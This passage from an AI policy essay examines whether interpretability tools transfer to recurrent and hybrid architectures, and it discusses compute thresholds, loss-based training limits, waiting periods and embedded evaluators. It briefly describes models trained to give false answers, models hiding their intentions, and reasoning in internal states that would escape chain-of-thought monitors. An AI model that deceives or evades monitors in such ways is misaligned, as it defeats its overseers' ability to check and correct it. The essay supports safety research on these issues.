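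In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested how well such methods carry over to Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, another modern recurrent design. They tried steering the models, reading their provisional guesses at the next word from their middle layers, and using a probe to recover correct answers from models trained to give false ones in certain circumstances. The methods mostly worked, and they could improve steering by using the recurrent networks' fixed-size memory.

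Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau found something similar in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, also from 2024. When Mamba recalled a fact, the important steps happened in much the same places as in a Transformer, and a method for editing single facts also worked. But they had to adapt one technique, which blocks attention between two chosen words to see what stops working, because Mamba has no attention.

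Small design differences can still mislead a tool. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and colleagues compared Mamba with a Transformer, using an automatic method to split each network's internal numbers into recognisable features. Most features had a close match in the other network, and so did the mechanism for continuing a repeated phrase. In Mamba, however, information about a word entered the memory one position later than expected, so a tool that checked only the word's own position would have missed it.

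This evidence is encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The models had fewer than ten billion weights, and they read text in order and predict the next piece, as Transformers do. The kind of brain-like system Byrnes expects might have much less in common with Transformers. Tools that can find where a model stores a fact also may not be able to detect that a model is hiding its intentions, which they can't yet do reliably even in Transformers.

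Safety researchers could run a good test now using hybrid models. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both have public weights, so a team could build its tools on Olmo 3, which is a Transformer, apply them unchanged to Olmo Hybrid, and record what fails. That would replace the 18 months assumed above with a measured figure, at least for this kind of switch.

Monitoring that relies on written reasoning is at greater risk. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, that monitors can read a model's plans only while the model has to write them down. Recurrent layers and hybrids don't change that, because the model still works through hard problems in text. A model that reasons in internal states could do the same work without writing anything for a monitor to read. Retraining the monitor wouldn't fix this, so a developer would need a different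 method. Pachocki suggests a successor to these monitors as an example of what laboratories should achieve before they go beyond an agreed limit.

### Compute thresholds and efficient models

A compute threshold puts legal duties on developers whose models take more than a set number of operations to train. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A threshold works as a warning only while the most capable models are also those that use the most compute, and a better architecture weakens that link.

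The link between training compute and capability is already weak. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, some with far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a threshold at that level misses capable models, and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

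Lowering a compute threshold tenfold doesn't add much time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. A new architecture with a 10× efficiency gain would cancel the whole reduction at once.

A tenfold gain in training efficiency would also change who could train such a model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 32,000 H100s, and that many chips are hard to hide. With the tenfold gain, about 3,200 would be enough.

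backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls McCandlish's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish new algorithms freely, on the grounds that governments would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If dangerous models need less compute than its designers assumed, smaller clusters matter too. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶. So the disclosure shows that the threshold misses some strong models, but not that the very strongest are cheap.

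### Common limits on loss

Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements of results, rather than resources. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A limit on loss would still apply to a new architecture that reached that loss with a tenth of the compute and so stayed below a compute threshold.

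The proposal also ties development to the readiness of safety methods, so a team that needs 18 months would in principle get them. Without such a rule, a team relying on a loss curve can have very little notice. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the pace before February 2026, but would take about 47 days at the pace since then.

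Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lays out:

- Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, as in the case of GPT-4o and o3.
- Developers could game it. A change in training might make the loss look worse without weakening the model, which would make evasion nearly free.
- A limit on pretraining alone could push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

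The figures support the first objection well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives losses of 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models at Anthropic had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

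People disagree more about how easily the measure could be gamed. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the proposal, thinks it would be easy to raise the loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter. David Manheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, although a developer trying to sabotage its own score could do so trivially.

Manheim's main complaint in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) is that losses can't be compared directly between companies. He noted that Anthropic cuts text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average loss per piece. If cutting the text into a tenth more pieces lowers one company's loss from 0.72 to 0.65, a loss limit of 0.70 would stop that company but not a rival whose model predicts the text equally well using fewer pieces.

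OpenAI staff answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment is simple. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing by the number of characters would give both companies the same score. Agreeing on a test text would be harder. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it does not want to share with competitors, and a public text would soon end up in somebody's training data.

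A new architecture could also complicate a limit based on loss. Researchers have only estimated the loss of some diffusion language models, so the limit would need a rule for such models before anyone builds a large one.

A limit on finished models also doesn't stop the search for new architectures. Lorica highlights Kaplan's point that laboratories could use the pause to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument and adds that a rival who stole the accumulated methods could end the pause abruptly. If laboratories applied several years of unused ideas together once a limit was lifted, the result would be the kind of jump that safety teams find hardest to prepare for. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models.

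### Waiting periods and evaluators inside laboratories

Under Amodei's proposal, a laboratory that trains a model much stronger than its predecessor would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this "speed limit" as one of five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing, evaluators who work inside laboratories with employee-like access, and pacing of the frontier more generally.

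Ninety days is enough to run behavioural tests and retrain probes for a familiar kind of network. It is only about a sixth of the 18 months assumed for rebuilding tools, so a team surprised by a new architecture would not have enough time. On the pessimistic timetable, the ninety days would move the model's first work on AI research from October 2027 to January 2028, when the tools would still be nine months from ready.

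Evaluators inside the laboratory would get more warning. They would see the new design seven months before release if they arrived when the large training run started in July 2027, and ten months before if they also had access to small experiments. Kaplan also supports embedded auditors, and wants them to check three measures alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But if confidentiality prevents evaluators from telling the researchers who build interpretability tools that the architecture has changed, the extra time helps only the evaluators' own work.

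AI companies sometimes delay training voluntarily. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. But the company chose the length of the delay, and competitors had no obligation to match it.

### Whether limits on compute would slow discovery

If much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, a cap on compute might slow the search for new architectures as well as the training of large models. Forethought draws two opposite lessons from this.

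On the optimistic reading, caps on training compute would stay effective for longer than people thought. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, but it assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years, a run at the cap could do what would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start, which is why the agreement's designers also want to restrict research on algorithms. Forethought estimates that progress at fixed compute amounts to a doubling every 13 months, which would make the multiple only about 13. Most of the progress behind that estimate came from the Transformer, so how long a cap would hold depends heavily on whether another architecture like it turns up.

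The pessimistic reading applies if compute keeps growing. AI 2040, a policy scenario, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought doubts that progress in algorithms could be slowed under those conditions, because a design whose advantage grows with scale becomes harder to overlook as training runs get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer yet, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily at today's scale that somebody would soon notice.

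*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows smoothly, it is about 1.8 at 10²² and 3.1 at 10²⁴. Careless tuning of the old method could easily hide the saving at 10²⁰. At 10²⁴ it would be hard to miss, so the proposed cap would not have kept this design secret from anyone allowed to use the full amount.

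In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half could have been developed even under a strict cap, set at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. Among the improvements that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year.

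Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count behind this conclusion is good evidence about the number of ideas but weaker evidence about their value, because it gives small adjustments the same weight as large ones. Developers under a cap might also have found other routes to the same improvements. The Transformer would have fit easily under a cap at GPT-2's level of compute, since the final training run of its smaller version used hundreds of times less. Such a cap would still have kept anyone from getting the much larger savings that came with scale.

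Davidson doubts that fixed compute would slow research as much as the long-run figures suggest. Companies probably compare a new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, so growth in compute has had little time to inflate the measured gain. This is a guess about companies' internal practice, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

Rising compute gives more warning mainly to the people who have it. Several large laboratories might notice the same new design within months of each other, which would make it harder for any one of them to keep it secret for long. A university group that can afford only small experiments would still see a 1.1-fold saving and not pursue the design.

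### Whether anyone would act on a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that visible signs may not lead to action. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the subjects who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three subjects sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. When a subject sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of subjects reported it.

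In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm works less by telling people about a fire than by making it socially acceptable to leave. Nothing similar exists for AGI, so people will keep waiting for a signal that won't come. Even experts close to the work may not see AGI coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away.

Grace replied in 2021 with *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubts that embarrassment explains the smoke experiment, because people may take others' calm as evidence that there is no danger. She also argues that groups deal with many hazards without a single decisive alarm. Evidence builds up, some people speak out, and it gradually becomes easier for others to act.

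The events of late 2026 fit Grace's account somewhat better. METR analysed OpenAI's loss data within two days, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. Researchers discussed limits openly and without apparent embarrassment. But most of the response was discussion, and it began only after OpenAI chose to release the numbers. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next range will bring. A laboratory could therefore obey a loss limit and still be surprised by what a model just short of that limit can do.

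A safety team can avoid some of this hesitation by deciding in advance what work each warning sign will trigger. Suppose that adapting a tool to a new design takes two researcher-years, and that not having it ready when the design takes over would be as bad as losing twenty. The work is then worth starting once the chance that the design takes over passes 10%. In the earlier examples, a candidate with a rare sign had a 34% chance of success, so the team would start the work, but it would not do so for a candidate with a common sign, which had a 6% chance.

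Hybrids have probably passed that point, since several organisations have already trained large ones, and safety work on them can start with public models. Internal-state reasoning has weaker evidence behind it and no settled design to build tools for. Until it has one, it is more useful to develop monitoring that doesn't depend on written reasoning, and to test it on today's models while they still produce written reasoning to check the results against.
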